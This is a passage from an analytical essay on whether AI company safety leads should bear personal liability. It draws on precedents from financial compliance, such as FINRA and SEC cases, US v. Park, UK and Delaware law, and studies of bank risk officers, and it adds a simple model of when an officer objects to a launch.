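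FINRA published the count to reassure compliance officers, and it covers only one rule. It leaves out both anti-money-laundering staff, like Telfer, and charges for other misconduct, such as giving FINRA false documents. The total number of compliance staff charged is therefore higher, though many of the additional cases would involve people who had done something plainly wrong.

The SEC has no count that matches FINRA's exactly. In 2015 Luis Aguilar, one of its commissioners, defended the agency's record by noting that it had brought fewer than ten cases against investment advisers' compliance chiefs who held no other post in the eleven years since a rule required advisers to have a compliance chief. Andrew Ceresney, the agency's head of enforcement, said that year that it charged compliance chiefs who took part in misconduct, obstructed investigators, or showed "a wholesale failure" to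 do their jobs. The Bar Association is comfortable with the first two categories but worried about the third. In 2018 the SEC upheld penalties against Thaddeus North, a broker's compliance chief, for failing "meaningfully to implement" compliance procedures, which seems a lower standard than wholesale failure.

In Britain, a regime that began in 2016 requires banks to assign responsibilities to named senior managers. By the spring of 2023 regulators appear to have fined only two senior bankers for breaching its conduct rules: Abarca, and Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. Neither was a compliance or risk officer, and Smith's failings at Sonali came before the regime started.

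### Why officers fear blame more than the counts suggest

On this evidence, regulators rarely scapegoat officers in the sense of punishing someone who had no power and sparing those who did. Martin similarly found little evidence that American regulators intended to hold compliance chiefs liable merely for running the compliance programme. A more common injustice is that a regulator penalises an officer who did make mistakes but not the more senior people who made larger ones. This happened to both Haider, who ran compliance, and Cummings, who made the loans.

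Compliance officers nevertheless worry a lot about personal liability, and with some reason. A charge can end a career even when the fine is small, and a one-in-500 chance each year adds up to about 4% over twenty years if the risk stays the same, which may feel high to someone who expects to do the job that long. Officers also can't tell exactly where a bad judgment becomes a "wholesale failure", and each publicised case reaches thousands of people who have never heard of FINRA's count.

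The official figures also omit dismissals, since no regulator counts the compliance officers who lost their jobs over a failure they couldn't have prevented. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank that failed in 2008, went through nine compliance chiefs in seven years, according to a study that Jotwell reviewed. The reviewer thought so many firings could frighten a successor out of reporting problems to the board. But the tenth chief did report them, perhaps because he felt no loyalty to a company that had treated his predecessors that way.

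FINRA's numbers are only limited reassurance for a safety lead. They come from routine cases at thousands of firms, and newspapers didn't cover most of those cases, while a catastrophe involving an AI model would produce intense demand for a culprit within days. FINRA also has a published policy of looking at senior management first, and investigators of an AI accident may not.

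## Whether lack of power protects a named officer in law

Regulators usually choose not to punish officers who couldn't have prevented a failure, but an officer has no right to that leniency. In court, lack of power can defeat some claims and weaken others, but it doesn't protect an officer who lied.

### Park and the "powerless" defence

The best-known American version of the defence comes from the prosecution of John Park, president of Acme Markets, which had 874 food shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in the Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and, despite some improvement, more contaminated food there in March 1972. The company pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where the jury convicted him on all five counts and the judge fined him $50 on each.

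In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him "responsibility and authority" to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew about the violation or had done anything to cause it. The majority thought the public could expect this much of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health.

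But the law does not require the "objectively impossible", so a defendant can argue that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. He has to produce some evidence, but the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power. Under a rule like this, the safety lead who advised a six-week delay would have a strong defence. She could produce her written advice and the safety framework, which gives the final decision to the chief executive, whose position is much closer to Park's.

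The defence is narrow. Park felt that he had done all he could by assigning sanitation to subordinates he considered dependable. The justices replied that even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to ensure elementary hygiene in 16 warehouses. He had also received a warning in the letter about Philadelphia that his system was failing, and largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. Similarly, the chief executive's control over a launch would not excuse a safety lead who left a flawed evaluation to her deputy, because she controlled the evaluation.

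Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would find it harder to argue that she was powerless, because the company's policy requires her approval and she could have withheld it. She would need evidence that refusing would have changed nothing, for example because the chief executive had already arranged to replace her. Fear of dismissal alone would probably not make refusal "objectively impossible".

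Jurors may also treat a job title as proof of power. Park's lawyer never asked the judge to instruct the jury on powerlessness, and the Supreme Court saw no serious error in leaving that instruction out. The three dissenting justices thought the instructions were circular because they told jurors little more than to convict Park if they found him accountable. The majority replied that the jury had understood that his position alone was not enough to convict him.

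Officers can be criminally liable under the rule in Park's case only if a statute punishes the company's violation without proof of a guilty mind, as the food and drug law did. A prosecutor could not apply the rule to a dangerous AI model without a comparable statute.

### What a British senior manager could reasonably do

Britain's regime for senior managers in finance takes account of power more flexibly. The Financial Conduct Authority can penalise a manager if her firm broke a rule, she was responsible for managing the relevant activity, and she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach. The regulator has to prove all of this. Parliament had meant to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that part of the law in 2016, before it took effect.

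A named officer's actual power affects whether she was responsible. Under its guidance, the regulator considers how the firm divided the work in practice as well as its official statements of responsibilities, so a manager can try to show that somebody else ran the activity listed under her name. Her power also affects what she could reasonably have done, so a risk officer who has no power to cancel a product does not fail in her duty by not cancelling it.

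A manager with no veto can usually still ask for missing evidence, request more staff, put her objection in writing, take it to the board, or refuse to give an assurance. Abarca had little control over TSB's supplier, but he could have declined to vouch for it. A manager in this position therefore still has to use whatever influence she has, and keeping records at the time will make it easier to prove that she did.

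Under a related British criminal offence, a senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years over a decision that causes a bank to fail. The offence covers managers who took or agreed to the decision, and those who failed to take steps they could have taken to prevent it. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in her position. A memo warning the chief executive would prove that she knew, but it would also be good evidence that she had behaved properly, unless she later signed off on the decision.

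These rules apply to financial firms, so they do not cover the safety lead of an AI company. If a legislature copied them for AI companies, she would need to know which responsibilities her employer had registered in her name, and whether they included the launch.

### An officer's duty to warn under Delaware law

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, and the relevant Delaware law concerns what officers owe the company and its shareholders. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, who was head of human resources at McDonald's, had let a culture of sexual harassment develop and had harassed employees himself. Laster (2023) held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, which no Delaware judge had expressly said before.

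An officer has to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings her important information about her area. She also has to look for red flags (signs of serious trouble), deal with those in her area, and report them upward. For a safety lead, the area would presumably include testing and safeguards. The duty to report suits someone with little authority, because she can pass on a warning without the power to act on it.

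A limited area of responsibility does not fully protect other executives either. Laster wrote that an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as "not in my area". Skadden's *The Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers, Like Directors* (2023) also cites his remark that a particularly egregious red flag might require an officer to speak up about matters outside her domain. A head of product who learns that a model can guide someone through making a pathogen may therefore have to raise it, even though someone else is the named safety lead.

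Liability requires bad faith. The officer must have consciously made no attempt to set up an information system, or consciously ignored red flags. Even gross negligence is not enough. A safety lead who tests honestly, reports the bad result and is overruled would be very hard to sue successfully on this basis.

Her report could also expose the people who overruled her to liability. One precedent that Laster relied on involved Tower Air, a bankrupt airline whose officers had allegedly done nothing after its director of safety told them about problems with aircraft maintenance. A federal appeals court let the claim against those officers proceed, writing that "lives are on the line". At that early stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the officers had acted in bad faith. But the precedent is encouraging for a safety lead, because the person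 who gave the warning was not the one being sued.

Directors may rely in good faith on what their officers tell them. If a safety lead knows that her testing programme is failing and hides this from the board in a reassuring report, she could be liable even though the directors are not. Laster explains this difference in liability in a similar way.

But the board normally decides whether the company will sue. Shareholders can bring the claim themselves only if they show that the board wrongly refused or that asking it would have been futile. In Fairhurst's case, the shareholders argued that the directors faced too much risk of liability to judge the claim against him fairly. The court rejected that argument because it found no valid claim against the directors, including over their response to red flags (Simpson Thacher, 2023). It therefore dismissed the case against Fairhurst on 1 March,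 about five weeks after ruling that it could go ahead (Laster, 2023, *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*).

The arrangement protects a safety lead from most shareholder suits, but it also lets directors who ignored her advice decide whether the company sues her. They would have a motive to blame her but might hesitate because her lawyers could demand documents that show what the board knew. If the company went bankrupt after a catastrophe, the trustee who took over its claims would have less reason to protect the directors.

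### How the SEC treats compliance officers

In *When the Nail Fails* (2020), a speech to compliance professionals, SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce gave her own views on the three kinds of case that Ceresney listed in 2015.

Lack of power does not matter when an officer takes part in misconduct or obstructs the agency. An officer who cannot control her firm can still refuse to help hide the theft of clients' money or to backdate compliance memos. One officer backdated such memos and then told examiners that she had written them on the dates shown.

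Peirce found the third kind, a "wholesale failure" by the officer to carry out her responsibilities, the most difficult. The SEC can charge such an officer with aiding and abetting the firm's violation, which requires recklessness, meaning that the danger was so obvious she must have been aware of it. Or it can charge her with causing the violation, for which it may need to show only that she should have known her act or omission would contribute to it. Under this negligence standard, which applies at least where the firm's own violation does not require intent, an officer who was short of staff and authority could still be liable for a weak procedure.

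An officer's lack of power helps her mainly because the SEC takes it into account before deciding whether to charge anyone. According to Peirce, the SEC has declined to impose personal liability on officers who were ill-equipped, overburdened or denied the resources they needed. She warned that charging officers over mere negligence could drive good people out of compliance work and encourage the rest to cover up failings. An AI company would have the same problem if its safety lead became afraid to record a failed test.

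The SEC used the third category in June 2022 against Jeffrey Kirkpatrick, the compliance chief of Hamilton Investment Counsel, an investment adviser in Georgia. It found that he had not acted adequately on signs that one of the firm's representatives had undisclosed outside businesses. Kirkpatrick settled, paid $15,000 and accepted a five-year bar from supervisory and compliance posts. The firm paid $150,000. Peirce supported the charges, although she had criticised earlier cases of this kind. Reviewing outside businesses is ordinary work for a compliance chief, so the SEC punished him for a failure within his job.

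### Two proposed frameworks

Two professional groups have tried to make the SEC's discretion more predictable. The New York City Bar Association's *Framework for Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector*, written by a compliance committee in 2021, proposes factors for the agency to weigh before charging an officer with wholesale failure: whether she made a good-faith effort, whether the failure concerned a central part of the compliance programme, and whether it persisted or she had several chances to fix it.

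The committee would treat lack of power as a mitigating factor. It would have investigators examine whether the chief compliance officer (CCO) ranked below the heads of similar control functions, had a say in important decisions, had adequate resources, and had enough authority to make decisions that could have prevented the misconduct. It objected to a system that makes officers personally responsible for conduct that "other human beings whom the CCO cannot control" ultimately determine.

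The first version of the National Society of Compliance Professionals' *Firm and CCO Liability Framework*, from late 2021, opens with the question of whether the officer had "nominal rather than actual responsibility, ability, or authority" to affect the conduct that broke the law. Later questions cover whether she lacked support from the firm's leaders, whether she escalated the problem, and whether management failed to respond. A "yes" to any of these questions counts against holding her liable.

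This wording would suit a safety lead, because an investigator would examine what she could do rather than her job title. In the society's surveys, 20% of respondents said they had too little authority to develop and enforce compliance policies, and 25% said they could not address weaknesses and raise concerns with senior management. The respondents were members of a body that campaigns for them, but the figures suggest that having authority in name only is a familiar problem in finance.

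The revised National Society of Compliance Professionals' *Firm and CCO Liability Framework* (2023) drops the word "nominal". The question is now whether management failed to give the officer actual responsibility, ability or authority. The new wording makes it clearer who is at fault when an officer has a grand title but no power, and her lawyer could use it to direct attention to the chief executive.

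Neither framework binds the SEC or any other regulator. The bar association describes its factors as nonbinding, and the society warns that using its framework does not guarantee any regulatory outcome. A safety lead could cite the frameworks by analogy when asking for leniency but could not rely on them as a defence in court.

### Two security officers and what they said

The two best-known American cases against technology officers involved heads of cybersecurity, whose job resembles a safety lead's. In both cases, hackers had broken in, but the charges concerned what the officers allegedly hid or said.

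In 2016, when Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer, hackers stole data on about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier breach at the time, and Sullivan had recently testified to it about Uber's security. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme for rewarding people who report software flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC about the breach until a year later, under new management.

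In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

Sullivan's case raises a concern about scapegoating because prosecutors never charged Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, although trial evidence showed that he had learned about the breach early on. But Sullivan took an active part in the concealment, so he does not meet the second test of a scapegoat. A safety lead in his position might have no authority to make the company disclose an incident, but she could refuse to help hide it.

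Timothy Brown led security at SolarWinds, whose software many government agencies used. Russian hackers inserted malicious code into one of its updates, and the company discovered the attack in December 2020. The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security.

In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the case, including claims about the company's disclosures after the attack. He let the fraud claims continue over a security statement on the company's website that described strong password rules and access controls. The SEC alleged that Brown had approved and promoted the statement while knowing that the company's practices were much worse. The SEC dropped the remaining case in November 2025 with no finding against him, and it cannot bring the same claims again.

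Some of the evidence came from Brown's own warnings. The SEC quoted an internal presentation in which he had written that the company's security left its critical assets "in a very vulnerable state". He had told his colleagues about the problem, as a security chief should, and the SEC used this to argue that he must have known the public statement was false.

A safety lead could easily end up with a similar pair of documents. Many AI companies publish a new model with a system card, which describes the model's tests, dangers and safeguards. Suppose a safety lead writes to the chief executive that the filters against dangerous biology questions are unreliable. The chief executive launches the model anyway, and she signs a system card that calls the filters robust. Her memo helps her against a claim that she ignored the danger, but it is strong evidence against her on a claim that she deceived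 the public. Being overruled on the launch would not excuse the false statement, because she could have corrected it or taken her name off the card.

A fraud claim usually has to show more than a mistaken opinion, so an optimistic forecast is not necessarily fraud. Brown's case also never reached a final judgment. A safety lead takes less legal risk by stating specifically what her team tested and what remains uncertain than by giving a broad assurance that a model is safe. The risk is greater at a company with public shareholders, which Anthropic has filed to become, because investors may rely on the company's safety reports.

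### What the AI rules place on individuals

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts its duties on developers. A developer of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The act also prohibits developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

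For a safety lead, the most useful part of SB 53 is its protection for whistleblowers, though it gives her no power to delay a launch. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, the developer may not retaliate against her for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly share its reports with their officers and directors.

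New York's RAISE Act came closer to creating a named officer. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but the penalties applied to the developer, not to those personnel. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

In Europe, the AI Act allows the Commission to fine companies that provide general-purpose models. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, has the most detailed rules on who is responsible for what. Signatories divide responsibility for severe risks among four roles: oversight by the board or a similar body; ownership by executives who manage the risky activities; support and monitoring; and independent assurance, such as internal audit.

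The monitoring role is closest to a safety lead's. It goes to at least one member of the company's executive management, who must not also be responsible for core activities that may create the risk, such as research or product development. Glaese is in charge of both research and safety at OpenAI, so giving Glaese the role would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, but the company may have assigned it to someone else.

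The Code also commits signatories to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a company denied its safety team these resources and then blamed the team's leader for weak tests, she could point to this commitment. But the Code gives her no veto, and regulators would hold the company, rather than her, to the commitment.

| | Who pays the penalty | Maximum | What it provides for the people in charge of safety |
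|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | $1 million per violation | Protection for those who report serious dangers |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | A designated senior compliance role in the version passed in June 2025 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company that provides the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Defined responsibilities and a commitment to adequate resources |

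None of these three sets of rules makes a safety lead personally liable for a catastrophe or for her company's failure to comply. But they lead to many more documents that she may write or sign. If she knowingly puts a false statement in one of them, her employer would face the fine under the AI statute, but a prosecutor or securities regulator could still pursue her under older fraud and obstruction laws.

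## What liability and authority each change in practice

If a statute made AI safety leads pay for catastrophes, they might well object to dangerous launches more often, because their own money would be at stake. But an objection prevents harm only if it stops or changes the launch.

### A model of the decision to object

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. An officer has to decide whether to object to a launch, and for now she considers only her own expected losses. They depend on five quantities:

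- c: what objecting costs her, for example in bonuses or goodwill
- p: the chance that the launch causes serious harm if it goes ahead
- L: the penalty she pays if harm follows and she stayed silent
- q: the chance that her objection stops the launch
- d: the share of the penalty she still pays if she objected on the record and the company launched anyway

If d is 1, objecting earns her no leniency. If d is 0, it clears her completely.

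Staying silent costs her pL on average. Objecting costs her c straight away, and there is still a chance of 1 − q that the launch goes ahead, a chance of p that it then does harm, and a remaining penalty of dL. The expected cost of objecting is therefore

c + (1 − q)pdL.

She objects if this is less than pL, which means that

c < pL[1 − (1 − q)d].

The right-hand side is the most she would pay to object. Suppose p is 2%, L is $2 million and c is $30,000. Silence then costs her $40,000 (2% of $2 million), and her choice depends on q and d.

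| Chance that objecting stops the launch (q) | Share of the penalty left after objecting (d) | Most she would pay to object | What she does | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0 | Stays silent | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | $40,000 | Objects, and the launch goes ahead | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | $20,000 | Stays silent | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | $40,000 | Objects | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | $36,000 | Objects | 0.2% |

An officer who can't stop the launch and gets no leniency for objecting has no reason to object, because she would lose $30,000 and still face the full penalty. If a recorded objection clears her, she writes a memo, but the launch goes ahead and is just as dangerous. Without leniency, she objects only if she has more than a 75% chance of stopping the launch.

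When q is smaller, a larger penalty can still make her object, but her objection prevents less harm. If q is 0.5 and she gets no leniency, a penalty above $3 million makes her object, which halves the chance of harm. If q is 0.1, the penalty has to exceed $15 million, and her objection lowers the chance of harm only from 2% to 1.8%. If q is zero, no penalty is large enough. In this model, q limits how much a penalty on the officer can reduce harm, and q is roughly her real authority over the launch.

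Leniency can persuade an officer with an even chance of success to speak up when the penalty alone would not. But once she has decided to object, full leniency leaves her no financial reason to care whether she succeeds. Suppose she could raise her chance of success, q, from 0.5 to 0.9 by spending a weekend persuading directors. That would save her $16,000 in expected penalties with no leniency (d = 1), and nothing with full leniency (d = 0).

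### Side effects of a personal penalty

If memos protect her, she will write a lot of them. Suppose a short memo takes time and goodwill worth $1,000 to her and clears her completely. If the penalty is $2 million, she gains by writing one whenever she puts the chance of harm above 0.05%. The chief executive would soon receive an objection to almost every launch and would have trouble telling the serious ones from the routine ones. The memos would then reduce q for the launch that most needed to be stopped.

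A powerless officer who gets no leniency loses $40,000 on average with each launch like the one in the example. With four launches a year, she needs another $160,000 in pay to make the job worth keeping, and she may resign before the next launch if she doesn't get it. If the company pays, its shareholders bear the expected cost of her penalty and she gains no power. This might be a good deal for a company that earns hundreds of millions of dollars from a launch. Braithwaite's pharmaceutical executives described a harsher version, in which a vice-president's duties included going to jail.

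The penalty also changes who applies. A candidate who puts the risk of each launch at 2% would want the extra $160,000. One who puts it at 0.1% expects to lose only $2,000 per launch and might take the job at the ordinary salary. The cheapest candidate to hire would be the one least worried about the company's models, and the company might sincerely regard that person as the most level-headed.

### What the model leaves out

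The biggest omission is conscience. Suppose the officer would feel a catastrophe as a private loss worth M dollars, on top of any penalty. Objecting is then worth a further qpM to her, because it makes the harm less likely. If q is 0.5 and she gets no leniency, she objects once M exceeds $1 million. Many people who choose to work on AI safety would surely feel worse than that about thousands of deaths, so a fine may add little to their existing motive. This motive also depends on q, although some people would object to a launch they had no hope of stopping, just to avoid taking part in it.

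Objecting can help or hurt an officer's reputation. She may become known as honest, which helps her if she needs another job, or as difficult, which raises c. Her own estimate of c also depends on her beliefs about her employer. It goes up if she thinks OpenAI fired its three safety researchers for raising concerns.

The model also assumes that the penalty always follows the harm. FINRA charges so few compliance chiefs that an officer might reasonably expect to escape the penalty. If she thought only one in ten officers would pay, her expected penalty would fall from $2 million to $200,000, and she would stay silent even if she held a veto.

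The model also leaves out the work a safety lead does before the launch decision. She controls her own testing, so a penalty for carelessness could reduce harm even if she had no formal power over the launch. Better tests might persuade the chief executive to wait. But if the penalty depends on what she knew, she also has a reason not to run tests that could reveal a problem.

Finally, q depends partly on what the chief executive stands to lose. The safety lead's memo proves that she warned him, and he is more likely to listen if he faces a penalty for ignoring warnings. Unlike a penalty on her, a penalty on him can therefore give her real authority.

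### What compliance officers report about their jobs

Surveys of compliance officers give some idea of how common these problems are, though the organisations behind the surveys usually have an interest in the answers.

In the surveys by the National Society of Compliance Professionals, q is presumably low for the 20% who reported too little authority over compliance policies. It may also be low for some of the other 80%, because the question was about policies, and an officer can have full authority to write the rules on conflicts of interest without any authority to stop a profitable deal.

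More of the society's respondents worried about liability than reported a lack of authority. Of those surveyed, 63% were concerned about being held liable for violations they had taken no part in, and 66% about being held liable for relying on a colleague's inaccurate data. Another concern was resources, which 70% thought their firm's compliance function lacked, though the head of almost any department might say the same. Cipperman Compliance Services, a consultancy quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Compliance Group Releases CCO Liability Framework* (2022), said that most compliance chiefs plead for more resources, while many managements feel they have already spent too much.

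These percentages are less reliable than they look. ThinkAdvisor describes a survey of 2,000 members, but the society's own document says it has about 2,000 members and does not state how many replied. If worried members were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *A Look at the NSCP’s Firm and CCO Liability Framework*, nearly all respondents to the December 2020 survey were "very or somewhat concerned" that regulators were expanding the role of compliance chiefs through personal liability. The society's document puts the share concerned at 72%, perhaps because it counted only the stronger answers. Someone who is somewhat concerned may never do anything differently.

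The society surveyed its members while preparing to ask regulators for a more lenient approach. Brian Rubin, a lawyer who helped write its framework, told ThinkAdvisor that members had "confirmed" their worry about being targeted. Consultancies have an interest too. ACA Group's *NSCP Firm and CCO Liability Framework Can Ease CCOs’ Liability Concerns* presents the survey results and then recommends hiring an outside compliance consultancy such as ACA.

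In a 2016 survey by the law firm DLA Piper, 81% of compliance officers were more apprehensive about personal liability than before, according to Security Magazine's *Compliance Executives Nervous as Regulatory Climate Shifts* (2016). The New York City Bar Association reports that two-thirds of the compliance chiefs in that survey would think more carefully about future roles because of the risk. That does not mean they would turn a job down, and the Bar Association acknowledges that highly qualified and motivated people still staff the profession.

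Pay has gone up, as the model would predict. A survey that Compliance Week reported in July 2024 put compliance chiefs' average base pay at more than $403,000, up 36% since 2021. But inflation was high in those years and the job was growing, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase, if any, compensated for liability risk. Compliance officers may also be less miserable than the liability surveys suggest. Nicodemus (2022) describes a survey in which more than half felt burned out, yet 60% were satisfied with their work.

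NAVEX, which sells compliance software, asked the survey question closest to q. Only 37% of its respondents said that senior leaders supported compliance when other concerns competed with it, according to JD Supra's *Insights from Recent NAVEX Global and KPMG Surveys*. In a 2016 survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, 35% of respondents said that their compliance chief helped develop or carry out the company's strategy. An officer who hears about a plan only after the company has committed to it has little chance of stopping it.

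### Risk officers with more standing

Surveys record how officers feel, but it would be more useful to know whether giving them more authority reduces danger. The closest evidence comes from banks, where researchers can compare risk officers' standing with later losses.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was in each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of its six components measured whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measured whether the board committee that oversaw risk had an independent director with experience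 in finance, and whether it met more often than the average bank's committee.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by tail risk, a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across the sample. Banks with a stronger risk function one year had lower tail risk the next. A rise of one standard deviation in the index (a typical difference between banks) went with tail risk that was 5.4% lower when comparing different banks, and 13.2% lower when comparing each bank with itself over time. Those reductions would take the average loss on such days from 4.7% to about 4.4% and 4.1%, respectively.

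Banks with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the sizes of the crisis effects, because other differences between the banks could explain some of them.

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also give its risk officer more status, without the officer causing the caution. Some of the study's evidence suggests this. Banks that suffered unusually large losses during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks in the following years, and did not strengthen them any faster. Some banks' appetite for risk apparently persists even after a bad year.

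Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed culture, but a bank might become more cautious and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked at how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A bank that followed its peers would have had a stronger risk function for reasons unrelated to any change in its own caution, and such banks still had lower tail risk. This helps, but banks of similar size may also share customers and regulators, which could affect their risk directly. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

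Even more important for a safety lead, the index measures standing rather than decision rights, and none of its components records whether the risk officer could block a trade. Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the officer's relative pay and the quality of board oversight separately. Better board oversight seemed to account for most of the lower tail risk and the smaller share of bad loans during the crisis, while the officer's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither factor had a clear effect on its own. The study is therefore decent evidence that a strong risk function as a whole makes a bank safer, but weak evidence that the officer's power is the reason.

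*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) reports that Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found better share returns in 2007 and 2008 at banks whose risk chief reported to the board, but no difference at banks that had a risk committee. This is only modest support for giving a safety lead direct access to directors, because a board that wants to hear from its risk chief is probably attentive in other ways, and share returns are an imperfect measure of danger even in a crisis.

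### When the law requires a risk officer

By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, broadly defined, and many still lost large sums. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 nevertheless required a more formal version of this arrangement. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

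Some banks appointed an officer only when the law made them, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues were better able to tell whether the appointment itself affected risk. They compared the change in risk at those banks with the change at banks that already complied in 2010. They also compared banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below them.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises 120 versions of an analysis of data from 2005 to 2018. The required committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no clear effect, and the post concludes that the requirement had no significant effect on risk.

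The evidence about risk chiefs is thinner, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for that comparison to work. A small effect could also exist without producing a significant result. The 2019 version found strong evidence that banks' risk fell after the act passed, but the act contained many other rules, and the fall could not be traced to the new committees and officers. Banks' annual filings used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but according to Drexel LeBow, one of the business schools involved, the increase had nothing to do with the required appointments.

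This study and Ellul and Yerramilli's are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. For the 2019 version, Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted a bank as having a risk chief if an executive's title included "risk", and they could not tell whether that person reported directly to the chief executive and the committee, as the act required. They mostly measured the effect of having the post, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured the standing of the person in it. A bank can satisfy the law with an officer whose q is close to zero. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012.

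### How an appointment can make others less careful

Appointing an officer without power may do harm. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that appointing a risk chief can make a bank more dangerous. They studied the 157 largest American banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). Using data from 1995 to 2010, they found that banks that appointed a risk chief went on to use more new and complex derivatives, the kind of contract that later did great damage in the financial crisis.

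The first of their two explanations is that the officers arrived aiming to get the highest return for a given amount of risk. Pernell, in a release from the American Sociological Association, says that risk chiefs "rebranded themselves" by cutting the financial cushions that banks had kept for safety, and came to see derivatives as a way to raise risk to the allowed limit. An officer whose job is to say no can easily look like a cost, and can look useful by helping the bank earn more.

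The second explanation is moral licensing, a term from psychology for the way people feel freer to do something doubtful after doing something good. A bank that appoints a risk chief shows itself and everyone else that it takes risk seriously, and its other managers may then relax. They may also relax for a simpler reason: they assume the new officer would have noticed anything dangerous.

An invented example shows how this could leave a company worse off. Suppose five managers each have an independent 20% chance of spotting and stopping a dangerous plan. The chance that at least one of them stops it is about 67%. The company then appoints an officer who has a 40% chance of stopping it, and the managers, trusting her, each become half as likely to do so. The combined chance falls slightly, to about 65%. If the officer had a 70% chance, it would rise to about 82%. In this example, she needs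 about a 45% chance of stopping the plan just to make up for the managers being less watchful.

Making her personally liable could strengthen the effect. The National Society of Compliance Professionals argues that penalising compliance chiefs who have done nothing wrong shifts responsibility away from managers and could "promote indifference" to the rules among other staff. This is plausible, since people tend to worry less about a disaster that somebody else will be held responsible for. Executives may also want the officer partly to protect themselves. Pernell told the University of Toronto that banks expected risk chiefs to reduce risky behaviour or at least keep executives out of jail.

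The derivatives study does not prove that the appointments caused the growth in derivatives. A bank that planned to trade more of them had a good reason to hire a risk chief first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions. Derivatives can also reduce a bank's exposure, so holding more of them does not necessarily mean more danger. The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because a bank could appoint a risk chief, expand its derivatives business and still have smaller losses on its worst days than it would have had without one. Moral licensing is harder to establish than the link between appointments and derivatives, because it depends on what managers were thinking.

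### How far banks resemble AI companies

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI companies. Researchers measured tail risk using thousands of trading days at dozens of banks, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Share prices would also be a poor guide to these developers' most serious risks, because a pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice would mostly hurt people who own no shares in the company. This weakens the case for expecting a strong safety function to work as well as a strong risk function, since a bank's risk officer warns colleagues about losses the bank itself will suffer, while a safety lead may have to persuade colleagues to give up revenue to protect strangers.

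The claim that chief risk officers have their own agenda probably applies less to safety leads, since many of them took up the work because they feared what AI could do. But they are under similar pressure to be useful. A safety lead who finds a way to launch on time will be more popular than one who keeps asking for six more weeks, and the company will take that into account when it chooses her successor.

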